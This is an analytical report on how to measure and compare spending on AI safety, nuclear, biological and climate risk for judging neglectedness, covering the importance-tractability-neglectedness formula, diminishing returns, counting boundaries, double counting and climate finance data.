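# Comparing spending on AI safety with spending on nuclear, biological and climate risk: how to count like with like

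## Neglectedness and why spending figures enter the comparison

Neglectedness means how few resources already go to a problem. People who rank global problems treat it as a sign of how much an extra dollar or worker would achieve, and many of them hold that AI safety is more neglected than nuclear, biological or climate risk. Their evidence is mostly spending figures. One answer on an internet forum, for example, compared two figures that count different things: the $140 million in grants that a single donor had ever made to reduce risks from advanced AI, and about $500 billion a year of climate finance. Its author added that even someone who thinks climate change is the more pressing problem might agree that AI safety is much more neglected.

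The donor was Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. By 2025 its total had grown to more than $450 million across more than 320 grants, according to its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*.

Figures like these influence what people work on. The essay *Against neglectedness* collects examples from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on which problems to devote their careers to. Its profile of climate change listed the US government's roughly $8 billion a year of direct climate spending among the arguments against working on the problem, and its profile of nuclear security marked that field down for being less neglected than others. The essay also describes repeated conversations in which people dismissed climate change with little more than "well, it's not very neglected". Funders use similar figures to recruit other funders. Coefficient Giving's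 *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put philanthropy for climate mitigation at about $9–15 billion in 2023, and estimated this at about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That gap is large, but far smaller than the factor of several thousand implied by the forum answer's two figures.

### The framework and its formula

The argument from spending comes from the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which Coefficient Giving created. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gave it units, with help from staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford.

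A donor wants to know how much good an extra dollar would do. That is hard to estimate directly, so the framework splits it into three factors.

Importance, which 80,000 Hours calls scale, is the good that would come from solving a problem. In the 2013 data that 80,000 Hours used, cancer caused about 8% of the world's ill health and malaria caused 2.7%, so cancer is more important in this sense. The importance of risks to civilisation is usually measured by how much solving them would reduce the chance of extinction.

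Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of a problem solved by a given percentage increase in the resources devoted to it. When 80,000 Hours adopted this definition, it used a doubling of resources as the test and explained that this might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and perhaps 1% where it is slow.

Neglectedness comes down to the number of people or dollars now dedicated to the problem. The fewer there are, the larger the percentage increase that one more dollar brings about. Written out, the three factors are:

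good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The percentages cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher whose work informed 80,000 Hours' version, went through the same factorisation in a 2016 talk, *Prospecting for Gold*. He said it is mathematically trivial because it adds terms that cancel out. He also noted that the last factor is one over the total amount of work being done.

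*Against neglectedness* objects that the formula is trivial. If the middle terms cancel, their real values cannot matter, and any other number could be multiplied and divided in their place. The essay also points out that the formula breaks down for a problem nobody has worked on, since any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. Both points are correct as algebra, but they matter less when the framework is used for estimation, because splitting a quantity into parts helps whenever somebody can estimate the parts better than the whole. Spending in particular is easier to estimate because it already exists and someone can try to add it up. Tractability requires a forecast, and 80,000 Hours regards it as typically the hardest factor to score. The forum post *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* observes that 80,000 Hours' own tractability scores are nearly constant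 across problems. When that happens, importance and spending determine how the problems rank.

How neglected a problem appears therefore depends heavily on what "dedicated to the problem" means, and the framework's users do not all mean the same thing by it. Coefficient Giving says that it prefers causes which receive less attention from others, "particularly other major philanthropists", which emphasizes private donors. 80,000 Hours counts money from any source, but since rewriting the framework it has counted only money spent with the intention of solving the problem. It found a wider count impractical, and it allows for the effort left out when it scores tractability. Cotton-Barratt says "uncrowdedness" instead of "neglectedness" because some people call a problem neglected when they mean that it deserves more than it gets. Spending figures cannot establish what a problem deserves. This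 report always uses neglectedness to mean how few resources already go to a problem.

### Diminishing returns

Low spending on a problem matters only because the first dollars usually achieve more than later ones. Cotton-Barratt compares this to a gold field, where the first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground, the next need shovels, and later ones need bigger teams and heavy machinery for each further ounce. His real-world example is mass vaccination, which he understood to have been perhaps the most cost-effective option in global health until the Gates Foundation paid for much of it. The best remaining option was then less cost-effective. In AI safety, he said, the first book on superintelligence was a pretty big deal compared with the 101st.

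80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of resources achieves the same amount. If R is the total already spent and k is a constant for the problem, the good done is k × ln R. Going from R to 2R adds k × ln 2, whatever R is. The value of one more dollar is the slope of that curve, k/R, so it is inversely proportional to the total already spent.

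Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of spending on a problem would solve 1% of it. If the world spends $100 million on the problem, an extra $1 million solves about 0.014% of it. If that total leaves out $900 million and the world actually spends $1 billion, the extra $1 million solves about 0.0014%. Undercounting the total tenfold therefore makes a donation look about ten times as effective as it is.

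On 80,000 Hours' scale, a problem's neglectedness score falls by two points for every tenfold increase in direct annual spending. A problem with $100 million scores 6, one with $1 billion scores 4, and one with $10 billion scores 2. Its staff are reasonably confident that one problem beats another when their combined scores differ by 4 or more, and treat a difference of 3 or less as a close call. A hundredfold miscount of spending shifts the score by 4 points, which is enough to turn a tie into a confident ranking unless the tractability score offsets it.

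The one-for-one relation holds only for logarithmic returns. More generally, the value of the next dollar can be modelled as proportional to R^−η, where η (eta) measures how steeply returns diminish and η = 1 is the logarithmic case. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a forum post, reports that Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 used η = 0.375 for GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for its work on global health. With that value of η, a tenfold error in the total changes the estimated value of the next dollar by a factor of about 2.4.

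The post ties η to the supply of opportunities. If funders take the best ones first, and the amount of money one can spend at or above a given cost-effectiveness x falls off as x to the power −α, then the value of the next dollar falls as total spending to the power −1/α. A field with many decent but unremarkable things to fund has a high α, so its returns fall slowly. In the discussion under the post, Cotton-Barratt still leaned towards the logarithmic picture for research breakthroughs, which are hard to find. He was less sure about *funding* research, since the supply of mediocre research to pay for may be unlimited. None of these works measures η for AI, nuclear, biological or climate risk. It is a working assumption that tenfold more spending makes the next dollar a tenth as valuable. If the true η is closer to the GiveWell figure, spending totals matter less than people who quote them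 suppose.

### When low spending misleads

Even with diminishing returns, the less funded problem may not be the better one to fund. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* describes a hypothetical case in which all other donors share the reader's values and knowledge, and give wherever the next dollar does the most good. They would move money to better opportunities until the last dollar did equal good in every problem they funded. The amount spent on each of those problems would then be no guide to the value of giving more, and the problems with no money would be the worst places to give, since that would be why nobody funded them.

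The post applies this to the logarithmic model, in which the value of the next dollar is (P + u)/r. Here r is the money others have put in, P is the importance and tractability the donor can see, and u is whatever the donor cannot see. If others give without regard to u, halving r doubles the donor's estimate of that value. If others know something about u, a small r still raises the estimate directly, but it is also evidence that u is low, which lowers it.

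Real donors are nowhere near that well informed or unanimous, so the objection weakens the inference without refuting it. But it does show that the reason for low spending matters. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good proxy only where others neglect the problem for bad reasons, and the main bad reason it suggests is that society undervalues future generations. That may well be true, but future generations would also benefit from avoiding nuclear war, pandemics and a hotter planet, so the argument supports work on all four risks and does not by itself put AI first.

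Some problems may not have diminishing returns. *Against neglectedness* gives the examples of a vaccine and of getting "friendly AI" research right, where nearly all the value arrives with the last piece and every hour of work leading up to it is equally necessary. This objection is weaker under 80,000 Hours' scoring, which treats a 10% chance of solving the whole problem as equal to a guaranteed 10% reduction. Early research then has value because it raises the probability of a solution, and there is no obvious reason why the easiest gains in probability would not also come first. For AI safety, any estimate of how quickly those gains run out is close to guesswork.

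Even a perfect spending total can only help us judge how valuable additional spending would be. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes this from how much the world should spend on a problem altogether, so a less neglected problem is not necessarily less important. Climate change, for example, might deserve the largest budget of any problem and still be a poor place for one more donation, if it already receives most of that budget.

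### The four risks and the four levels

80,000 Hours warns that a narrow, carefully chosen problem tends to look better than a broad one. Malaria looks better than "global health" partly because someone selected it as a promising part of that field. 80,000 Hours also insists that importance and neglectedness refer to the same problem, since the result depends on their ratio. Anyone comparing the four risks therefore needs to fix the scope of each before counting the money spent on it.

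AI catastrophe means harm on a global scale from advanced AI through misuse, accidents or harmful effects on society, the routes that Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists. AI safety is work to reduce the risk of such a catastrophe. Nuclear risk covers nuclear war, deliberate or accidental, and nuclear terrorism, but not accidents at power stations. Biological risk covers pandemics of any origin and deliberate biological attacks. Climate change covers the damage from human-caused warming, whether moderate or extreme. It is the broadest category because the other three include only disasters.

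Once the scope is fixed, the comparison still needs a boundary, which is the rule for what counts as spending on a problem. The four levels below run from the narrowest boundary to the widest. This scale was made for this comparison, and the funders above do not use it.

| Level | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: dedicated philanthropy | Private grants whose stated purpose is to reduce the risk | Coefficient Giving's support for Cybench, a test of how dangerous AI models could be in cyberattacks |
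| Level 2: dedicated spending | Level 1 plus government and company programmes whose main purpose is to reduce the risk | The budget of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body |
| Level 3: apportioned spending | Level 2 plus the share of mixed-purpose programmes attributed to the risk | Part of the cost of a disease surveillance network that tracks ordinary flu and would also detect a new pandemic |
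| Level 4: all relevant spending | The full cost of everything that lowers the risk, whatever its purpose | The whole price of a wind farm, although its customers mainly want electricity |

The levels differ most in how much spending they count for mixed-purpose programmes, which reduce the risk but also serve other aims. Suppose the surveillance network costs $90 million a year and a third of its work bears on pandemics. The same network then adds nothing to biological risk spending at levels 1 and 2, $30 million at level 3 and $90 million at level 4.

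## Deciding what to count

The four levels determine whose money to count and how much of a mixed-purpose programme to include. Other choices, such as whether to use pledges or payments and whether to cover one year or many, can change a total just as much. Researchers need to make all these choices before looking up any figures. Otherwise they may be tempted to use whichever number is easiest to find for each risk, and those numbers follow different rules.

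### Purpose and payers

A count by stated purpose includes money only if the payer meant it to reduce the risk. This is fairly easy to check, because most grants and budget lines state an aim. Money aimed at a problem also probably does more for it per dollar than money that helps by accident. A count by actual effect includes everything that lowers the risk. This better reflects diminishing returns, because work already done leaves less for new money to do, whatever the reason for the earlier work.

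Counting work by its effect on safety, rather than by its intent, can give a much larger total. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a forum post from 2020, starts from low estimates of the field's size. One of them, from 2018, came to $9.09 million and left out people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for reasons other than safety. The post argues that academics in neighbouring areas contribute at least on the same order as the people who set out to make advanced AI safe. Research on robustness, for example, makes a system harder to break with noisy inputs, which is useful both commercially and for safety. Some readers thought the post overvalued accidental help. One guessed that deliberate efforts accounted for about 70% of the value, because the core problems need people who are trying to solve them. Another remarked that nobody would call animal welfare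 well funded just because many academics study animals. A count by effect therefore needs some cut-off for relevance, or almost every field will look crowded.

If one risk's total goes by purpose and another's by effect, the first will look more neglected even where the two receive identical funding.

The next choice is whose money to include. A donor who wants to know what other donors have missed may count only private grants, which many foundations publish. But spending from any source uses up opportunities. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* cites an estimate that in the 2000s wider childhood vaccination could have saved lives in sub-Saharan Africa for about $300 each at 2025 prices, a tenth of what the cheapest life-saving programmes cost today. Organisations such as Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, have since taken most of those opportunities. Someone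 who counted only gifts from individuals would wrongly conclude that most of them remained.

Excluding government spending shrinks the totals most for risks that governments handle, and excluding company spending shrinks them most for risks where the work happens inside firms. Government money may be an imperfect substitute for donations, which is a reason to list it separately rather than leave it out.

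### How much of each cost

Suppose a hospital needs a new ventilation system. An ordinary one costs $10 million, and one that also filters out airborne viruses costs $11 million. The full cost of the safer system is $11 million, and its incremental cost is $1 million.

The incremental figure is the better measure of what the hospital gave up to reduce the risk, because the hospital would have spent the other $10 million anyway. But this figure doesn't appear on any invoice, so somebody has to estimate the price of the ordinary option. If the safer option becomes cheaper than the ordinary one, the incremental cost is negative. Full costs appear in accounts and don't need this estimate, but they can make a total much larger, as when a climate figure includes the whole price of every electric car. The hospital's full cost is eleven times its incremental cost.

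Deciding how much of a mixed-purpose programme to count is a related problem with a different answer. A third of the work of the $90 million surveillance network described above bears on pandemics, so $30 million could be counted. Yet dropping that work might save only $10 million, because tracking ordinary flu would need most of the same laboratories and staff. Both figures are defensible. Leaving the network out is simpler and avoids arguments about percentages, but it treats a real contribution as zero, while including all $90 million overstates it. Officials sometimes supply the percentage, as in the US biodefence budget. Otherwise the analyst has to choose one.

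*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* shows how much can depend on that choice. Its model begins with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. It then estimates the relevant share of their work as

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where C is the share of AI research that aims at greater capability, CS is the part of that which overlaps with short-term safety, S is the share that aims at short-term safety directly, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety. Finally, it treats a unit of this work as 80% less effective than a unit of deliberate safety work.

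With invented values of C = 80%, CS = 10%, S = 5% and SL = 20%, the relevant share is 2.6%. Out of 90,000 researchers that is 2,340, which the SL discount reduces to the equivalent of about 470 deliberate safety researchers. If SL is 2%, the equivalent is about 47. This sort of exercise can support a range at most. The post warns readers not to trust its model's averages and asks them to put in their own values.

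### Pledges, years and places

Funders announce money before they spend it. A foundation might pledge $500 million over five years, budget $100 million for the first year and pay out $40 million that year. Only the $40 million is actual spending. Pledges appear first, however, and show where a fast-growing field is heading. Budgets are often a workable compromise for governments, which publish them regularly. When a field's spending jumps one year and drops the next, the most likely reason is that someone recorded all of a multi-year grant in the year it was announced. Whether the analyst uses pledges, budgets or payments, they need to convert all amounts to one currency and one year's prices.

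Whether to count a single year of spending or a running total should depend on how long the spending keeps its effect. 80,000 Hours points out that malaria nets last only two years, so the returns to buying more depend on what everyone spends in that period. For a vaccine, which is a one-off solution, all past research spending matters.

Annual spending and the running total of spending can rank fields differently. If spending has grown at a constant rate f, Cotton-Barratt shows in an essay on the value of research that the running total is this year's spending divided by 1 − 1/(1 + f). For small f, this is close to this year's spending divided by f. If two fields each receive $100 million this year, but one has grown by 3% a year and the other by 40%, their running totals are about $3.4 billion and $350 million. The two fields look equally neglected on annual spending, but the faster-growing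 one looks about ten times more neglected on the running total.

Counting past spending could matter a good deal for AI safety. 80,000 Hours notes that a movement to reduce the risk of nuclear war has existed since the 1950s, while efforts to reduce AI risk are much more recent. But a running total for an old field includes money that no longer achieves anything, because treaties lapse, stockpiles expire and experts retire.

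For research, Cotton-Barratt finds uses for both the running total of spending and annual spending. If a problem has only one funder, who can spend a dollar now or wait a year, the benefit of spending it now is kB/z, where B is the value of having the solution a year sooner, z is the running total and k reflects how likely the next stretch of work is to succeed. If other people also fund the problem, and carry on regardless of what this funder does, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year, where R is annual spending when the solution arrives, so the dollar's value depends on annual spending instead.

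In his example, nuclear fusion, he assumes spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent a hundred times what it has spent so far. On those assumptions, an extra dollar of research is worth about $22 to society. If the count had missed half the spending, and the real figure were $10 billion a year, the extra dollar would be worth only about $11.

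All four risks cross borders, as do the results of research, which favours counting spending worldwide rather than in one country. National figures are easier to find and often more reliable, but they can mislead because countries divide their money among the risks in different proportions. If the world spends $1 billion on each of two problems, and the United States pays $600 million of the first total and $100 million of the second, American figures make the second problem look six times as neglected as the first.

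The remaining choice is between past and expected spending. The main reason to use past spending is that it is on record. The reason to use forecasts is that some of these dangers are years away, and money that arrives before then will also help. A field that spends $100 million a year now and grows by 40% a year will be spending about $540 million a year in five years. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to allow for future effort, and suggests looking at the direction of spending as well as its current level. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* predicts that universities will do more and more, with a good chance that their work will eventually far exceed the deliberate effort. An analyst who uses a forecast for one risk needs one for every risk. Estimates of what a problem *needs* are different from forecasts, and using one as a forecast can make a badly underfunded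 problem look crowded.

### Money that turns up twice

Money often passes through several organisations on its way to the people who do the work. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a grantmaker, which keeps $1 million for its own costs and passes $9 million to a laboratory. Someone who adds the donor's gift, the grantmaker's grant and the laboratory's spending will get $28 million, although the field received only $10 million.

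The remedy is to count money at only one point on its route. Counting at the source shows who paid. A government grant that reaches a laboratory through a charity is still government money, so it belongs at level 2, not level 1. Counting at the end gives a better idea of how much work was done in a given year, but the analyst must then add back the grantmaker's costs.

Overlapping categories also cause double counting, even without a transfer. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* estimates that perhaps a third of deliberate AI safety work takes place at universities. To avoid counting this work twice, the post counts all of it as deliberate safety work and leaves it out of the academic total.

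Some spending can fairly be counted towards two causes. For example, a test of whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon bears on both AI risk and biological risk. At levels 1 and 2, the main purpose of the grant or programme should decide which cause the money counts towards, with an even split if neither purpose is clearly the main one. At level 3, each cause is assigned a share of the cost, and the shares add up to no more than the whole. At level 4, the full cost is counted under each cause. This is right for each risk considered separately, because the test uses up an opportunity in both fields, but it means the two totals cannot be added together.

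### Spending that may raise the risk

Some weapons programmes and some AI development may make a catastrophe more likely, but spending on them should not be subtracted from spending on prevention. A dollar spent on weapons does not cancel a dollar spent on arms control, and the subtraction can give an absurd result. If the world spent $1 billion on reducing a risk and $50 billion on activities that raise it, the net total would be minus $49 billion, and it would make no sense to ask what a 1% increase in that total would achieve.

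Only spending that reduces the risk belongs in the total, because only that spending uses up opportunities to reduce it. Spending that increases the risk belongs in a separate record, where it helps readers judge the problem's importance, including how large the danger is and how fast it is growing. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* concludes that AI safety probably keeps its priority, partly because the field is still extremely small relative to investment in AI capabilities. That ratio is a reason to worry about AI, but it isn't evidence that another dollar of safety research would achieve much.

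People often disagree about whether spending reduces a risk or raises it. *Against neglectedness* gives the example of climate activists who campaign for and against nuclear power or geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate to offset warming). It argues that 80,000 Hours' definition would count all of their spending as resources even if the two sides cancelled each other out perfectly, making climate change look less neglected. An analyst who believes that one of these campaigns raises the risk should move its cost to the separate record and disclose that judgement, since someone who disagrees would move the opposing campaign's cost instead.

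### The consistency rule

With so many defensible choices, it would be worrying if the value of a donation depended on which of them an analyst happened to make. It need not. Let S be the value of solving the whole problem and R the amount now spent on it. Let e be the share of the problem that a 1% rise in R would solve, divided by 1%. This is tractability, written as what economists call an elasticity. A 1% rise costs R/100 dollars and solves e/100 of the problem, so one dollar solves e/R of it:

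value of an extra dollar = S × e / R

Now widen the boundary until it takes in k times as much spending. The extra dollar buys what it bought before and solves just as much. But 1% of the new total is k times as many dollars, so a 1% rise now solves k times as much of the problem. Both e and R have grown by a factor of k, and it cancels:

S × (k × e) / (k × R) = S × e / R

The consistency rule follows: tractability and spending must refer to the same boundary, and then the choice of boundary does not change the answer.

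Suppose an extra $1 million would solve 0.0002% of a problem. Spending on it comes to $50 million on a narrow count and $5 billion on a wide one.

| Figures used | Spending (R) | Share solved by a 1% rise | Implied effect of an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count throughout | $50 million | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |
| Wide count throughout | $5 billion | 0.01% | 0.0002% |
| Wide tractability with narrow spending | $50 million | 0.01% | 0.02% |

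In the last row, the analyst divides the effect of an extra $50 million by the cost of an extra $0.5 million, which overstates the value of a donation by a factor of 100. Pairing narrow tractability with wide spending understates the value by the same factor.

The cancellation is exact only for small increases. 80,000 Hours scores tractability by imagining a doubling of spending, and returns diminish much more over an extra $5 billion than over an extra $50 million. If returns are logarithmic in the wide total, each million of the extra $5 billion solves on average about 0.00014% of the problem instead of 0.0002%. This error, a factor of about 1.4, is small compared with a factor of 100.

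The fewer projects a boundary takes in, the less safe it is to assume logarithmic returns, under which ten times the money makes the next dollar a tenth as valuable. Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic returns relies on an area containing many unrelated problems, some far harder than others. He tried a simple model with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and effort spread evenly across those still unsolved. When total effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of another unit fell by a factor of about 1.4, rather than the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns imply. With 200 problems covering a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

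It is easy to mismatch boundaries by accident, especially when tractability comes from a rule of thumb. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, a forum post, takes as its baseline a problem for which doubling resources would be expected to solve 10%, and argues that most problems are within a factor of ten of that baseline in either direction. Its reasoning is that multiplying resources by 1,000 would give humanity much better than a 10% chance at very hard projects, such as starting a Mars colony. That may be true if "resources" means everything going into the project. For the problem in the table, though, a thousand times the narrow count is $50 billion, only ten times what the world already spends by the wide count. Anyone who divides the baseline figure by $50 million has probably made the mistake in the last row.

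A ranking by neglectedness alone leaves out e, so nothing offsets a change in R. Widening the boundary can therefore change the order, because the problems' totals generally grow by different factors. Suppose problem A receives $50 million on a narrow count and $5 billion on a wide one, while problem B receives $200 million and $400 million. A is four times more neglected than B on the narrow count, but B is 12.5 times more neglected than A on the wide count. Using the same boundary for both problems makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show which order is the better guide to giving, because that depends on the tractability figures that the ranking ignores.

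### Direct effort, and whether "dedicated" means anything

80,000 Hours counts only effort aimed directly at a problem and accounts for indirect effort in its tractability score. It gives the example of ageing. Little money goes directly into preventing the causes of ageing, but biomedical research as a whole receives far more and probably accounts for most of the progress. Ageing therefore looks very neglected on a direct count. However, biomedical researchers will already have tried many of the promising approaches, so doubling the small direct effort would solve less of the problem than one might expect, and the tractability score should be lower. 80,000 Hours says that a wider count, with indirect effort weighted by how much it helps, should give roughly the same answer if it is used for both neglectedness and tractability.

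This applies the consistency rule and spares the analyst from pricing every indirect contribution, but it works only if someone lowers the tractability score to account for those contributions. 80,000 Hours' tractability scores are nearly constant across problems, which is hard to reconcile with their accounting for very different amounts of indirect effort. The convention may be sound but the reductions too small, in which case the problems with the most indirect effort look better than they should.

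A more basic objection from critics of the framework is that it is arbitrary which dollars count as "dedicated to solving the problem", so the question of how neglected a problem is has no precise answer. They are right that the choice is arbitrary, since nothing about a flu laboratory settles whether its budget is pandemic spending. But the consistency rule mostly answers the objection when all three factors are used, because an arbitrary boundary does no harm if tractability and spending share it. The objection still applies to rankings by neglectedness alone.

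The critics also doubt that anyone can estimate tractability without already knowing what a donation would achieve, which would make the spending total unnecessary. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, a thesis chapter on the methods of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, comes close to this view. It argues that once hopeless problems are ruled out, comparing two problems amounts to comparing the best known solutions to each, because the numbers have no other source. The example in the table supports this, since both of its tractability figures come from the assumption that $1 million solves 0.0002% of the problem. But nobody has such a figure for speculative research, and it may be easier to guess what a field twice as large would accomplish than what one more grant would.

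Even so, the chapter uses spending as a sign of how far returns have already diminished. A donor can also set aside a problem that others will solve anyway, without studying any particular solution. A rough total is enough for both judgements, but a hundredfold error could reverse them.

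## Counting spending on climate change

Climate Policy Initiative (2026), a research and advisory organisation, announced in June that annual global climate finance first exceeded $2 trillion in 2024. "Climate finance" covers money for cutting emissions (mitigation) and for coping with a warmer climate (adaptation). The forum answer that compared AI grants with climate finance used an older climate finance figure of about $500 billion.

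Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, put global climate finance at $2.008 trillion for 2024 and give a preliminary $2.06 trillion for 2025. The 2025 figure is much less reliable because only five of their 22 datasets had full data for that year, and those five accounted for only 22% of the finance from 2019 to 2024. For most of the rest, they used outside growth rates or extended past trends. The figures below are for 2024 unless another year is given.

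### Who pays, and what counts

Very little of the $2 trillion resembles a donation. Grants came to $134 billion, less than 7%, and nearly all the rest was debt or equity, which includes a household's payment for an electric car. Banks and other commercial financial institutions provided $572 billion, households $333 billion and corporations $327 billion. Governments paid $140 billion directly, and most of the other public money came from development banks and state-owned banks and companies.

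The methodology for Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025), which the 2026 edition still follows, counts commitments rather than payments because consistent data on payments do not exist across so many payers. It also counts loans in full, so a $100 million loan that the borrower repays with interest adds as much to the total as a $100 million gift. Some of the spending it counts as grants is not a gift in the ordinary sense, such as government spending on public car chargers.

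Some spending is excluded to avoid double counting. Company research and new solar panel factories are left out because the price of the finished panels already covers them. Feed-in tariffs, which are guaranteed payments for renewable electricity, are left out because they pay back an investment that is already in the total. Guarantees and insurance are excluded because the money may never be paid. Other exclusions are matters of judgement. Nuclear power is left out because of continuing debate about its risks and benefits, and plug-in hybrid cars are left out because their emissions depend on how people drive them.

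Changes to these rules can move the total by more than most fields spend. The 2025 edition put the 2019 total at $900 billion, and the 2026 edition puts it at $1,000 billion, mainly because of a new way of accounting for green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects. Abraham and colleagues applied their new methods to every year, and the 2023 total fell slightly, from $1,903 billion to $1,891 billion. Growth between 2019 and 2023 is 111% in the old series and 89% in the new one. Combining the 2019 total from the old edition with the 2024 total from the new one would give growth of 123%, compared with 101% in the new series alone.

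### Two totals that match by accident

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes its own figures for energy investment. Abraham and colleagues compare the two sets for 2024. The totals differ by about 1% when fossil fuels are excluded.

| Part of the total, 2024 ($ billion) | Climate Policy Initiative | IEA |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable power | 899 | 760 |
| Energy storage | 51 | 57 |
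| Electricity grids | 1 | 388 |
| Nuclear and other clean power | Not counted | 72 |
| Low-emission fuels | Within renewable power | 20 |
| Efficiency and other end uses in buildings and industry | 386 | 418 |
| Transport | 492 | 312 |
| Other mitigation, such as land use and waste | 76 | Not counted |
| Adaptation, and projects that serve both aims | 100 | Not counted |
| Total without fossil fuels (parts may not add up because of rounding and small items) | 2,008 | 2,031 |

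The two totals agree by coincidence, because large differences between their rows nearly cancel. Climate Policy Initiative counts about $495 billion more than IEA in the rows where its figure is higher, and IEA counts about $517 billion more in the other rows. Each difference is around a quarter of the total.

Grids account for most of the amount by which IEA's total exceeds Climate Policy Initiative's. IEA counts all investment in grids, while Climate Policy Initiative counts only lines that connect exclusively to renewable power plants. Neither is a good estimate of what the world spends on grids to reduce emissions. Climate Policy Initiative is testing a method that falls between the two. If renewables made up 80% of the generating capacity that a country added over five years, 80% of its spending on new connections would count. If they made up 60%, none would, because the threshold is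 67%. Spending on repairs and reinforcement has a lower threshold. The method gives $121 billion for 2024, which Abraham and colleagues leave out of their total for now.

IEA also reports $1,201 billion of fossil fuel investment, bringing its total for all energy to $3,232 billion. The fossil fuel investment is risk-increasing spending and belongs in the separate record. For 2026, IEA expects about $1.2 trillion of investment in fossil fuels and $2.2 trillion in other energy, according to OGN News (2026).

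### Full and incremental cost

The figures in the transport row differ in coverage and in how much of each vehicle's price they count. Climate Policy Initiative counts the full price of an electric car. The IEA counts only the incremental cost of cars and other equipment that uses energy (*Tracking energy investment*, 2026).

As an example with invented prices, suppose people buy a million electric cars in a year. A similar petrol car costs $30,000, and driving on electricity saves $8,400 in fuel over the car's life.

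| Price of the electric car | Full cost | Incremental cost at purchase | Incremental cost after fuel savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | $35 billion | $5 billion | −$3.4 billion |
| $29,000 | $29 billion | −$1 billion | −$9.4 billion |

At the higher price, the full cost is seven times the incremental cost. At the lower price, the incremental cost is negative, and IEA would record nothing because it leaves out cases where switching reduces investment. The count would then omit a million cars that cut emissions just as much as they do at the higher price. Leaving out the negative cases also makes IEA's figure higher than a true net cost would be.

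The gap between $492 billion and $312 billion is much smaller than a factor of seven. The two rows cover different things, so the smaller gap does not mean that electric cars cost more than twice as much as petrol ones. The IEA includes plug-in hybrids and more efficient conventional vehicles. Climate Policy Initiative leaves those out but includes public transport, waterways and some urban development.

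Both organisations count some items at full cost and others at incremental cost. The IEA counts only the incremental cost of cars, heat pumps and factory motors, but the whole capital cost of a solar farm, even though a power company that did not build the farm would probably have had to pay for another source of electricity. Climate Policy Initiative counts the full cost of electric cars and solar farms, but only the incremental cost of efficient buildings. For a certified green building, it estimates the total cost, then the share due to greener construction, then the part of that share that saves energy. To use invented figures, if greener construction made up 5% of the cost of a $50 million office, and 60% of that 5% went on saving energy, $1.5 million would count.

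Another weakness of full cost is that it understates progress when technology becomes cheaper. According to the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026), the world installed 55 gigawatts of solar power in 2015 for $170 billion and 580 gigawatts in 2025 for $400 billion. Investment grew by a factor of 2.4, while installations grew by a factor of about ten.

### Buying a solar panel to save money

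Many of these purchases would make sense even if climate change were not a concern. Abraham and colleagues attribute three quarters of the growth in private climate finance since 2019 to profit-driven investment by financial institutions and corporations, and the rest to household purchases. Households spent $111 billion on battery electric cars and $87 billion on small solar systems in 2024, helped by falling prices and subsidies. A boom in small solar systems made up 86% of Pakistan's climate finance. Ethiopia moved to halt imports of petrol and diesel cars largely because it spends so much on imported fuel and has plenty of renewable power.

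Security is another motive for spending on clean energy. The IEA estimates that clean energy, electrification and efficiency saved the five largest fuel-importing regions about $260 billion in fossil fuel imports in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Clean energy investment saved fuel importers $260 billion in 2025*.

The case for counting this money is that it cuts emissions. A solar panel displaces the same amount of coal whether its owner bought it to help the climate or to lower the electricity bill. It also leaves donors with one fewer opportunity to cut emissions.

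The case against counting purchases such as electric cars is that they would happen anyway. If so, the money isn't a response to the risk, and including it makes the world look far more committed to preventing climate change than it is. A total that includes these purchases is also a poor guide to whether work that markets won't pay for, such as cutting methane from rice fields, is already well funded. Energy, transport and buildings received 95% of mitigation finance in 2024. Abraham and colleagues estimate that annual investment would need to be about 2.5 times its 2024 level in energy, but 31 times in industry and 153 times in farming, forestry and other land use.

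Many of these purchases pay off only because of public policy, some of it adopted for the sake of the climate, so it is too strong to say that they would all have happened anyway. American households could claim tax credits of 30% on efficiency improvements, and India subsidises rooftop solar. China's climate investment fell sharply in 2025 amid uncertainty over how the country would price renewable power. IEA's *Government energy spending* describes public money as having an "undeniable role" in the rise of energy investment. Earlier support also helped to make solar and wind cheap enough to sell without it, so today's commercial investment is partly the result of past climate policy.

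An analyst who believes that the purchases would happen anyway can instead lower the estimate of how much warming remains to be prevented, which reduces the importance of the problem. Doing this and also counting the purchases as resources would be a mistake, because the same solar panels would then make climate change look both less important and less neglected. This mistake is easy to make because forecasts of warming often assume continued growth in clean energy.

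The most reasonable approach is to count commercial purchases in full at level 4, in part at level 3, and not at all at levels 1 and 2. The same choice arises for AI companies' work on the safety of their own products.

### Keeping adaptation separate

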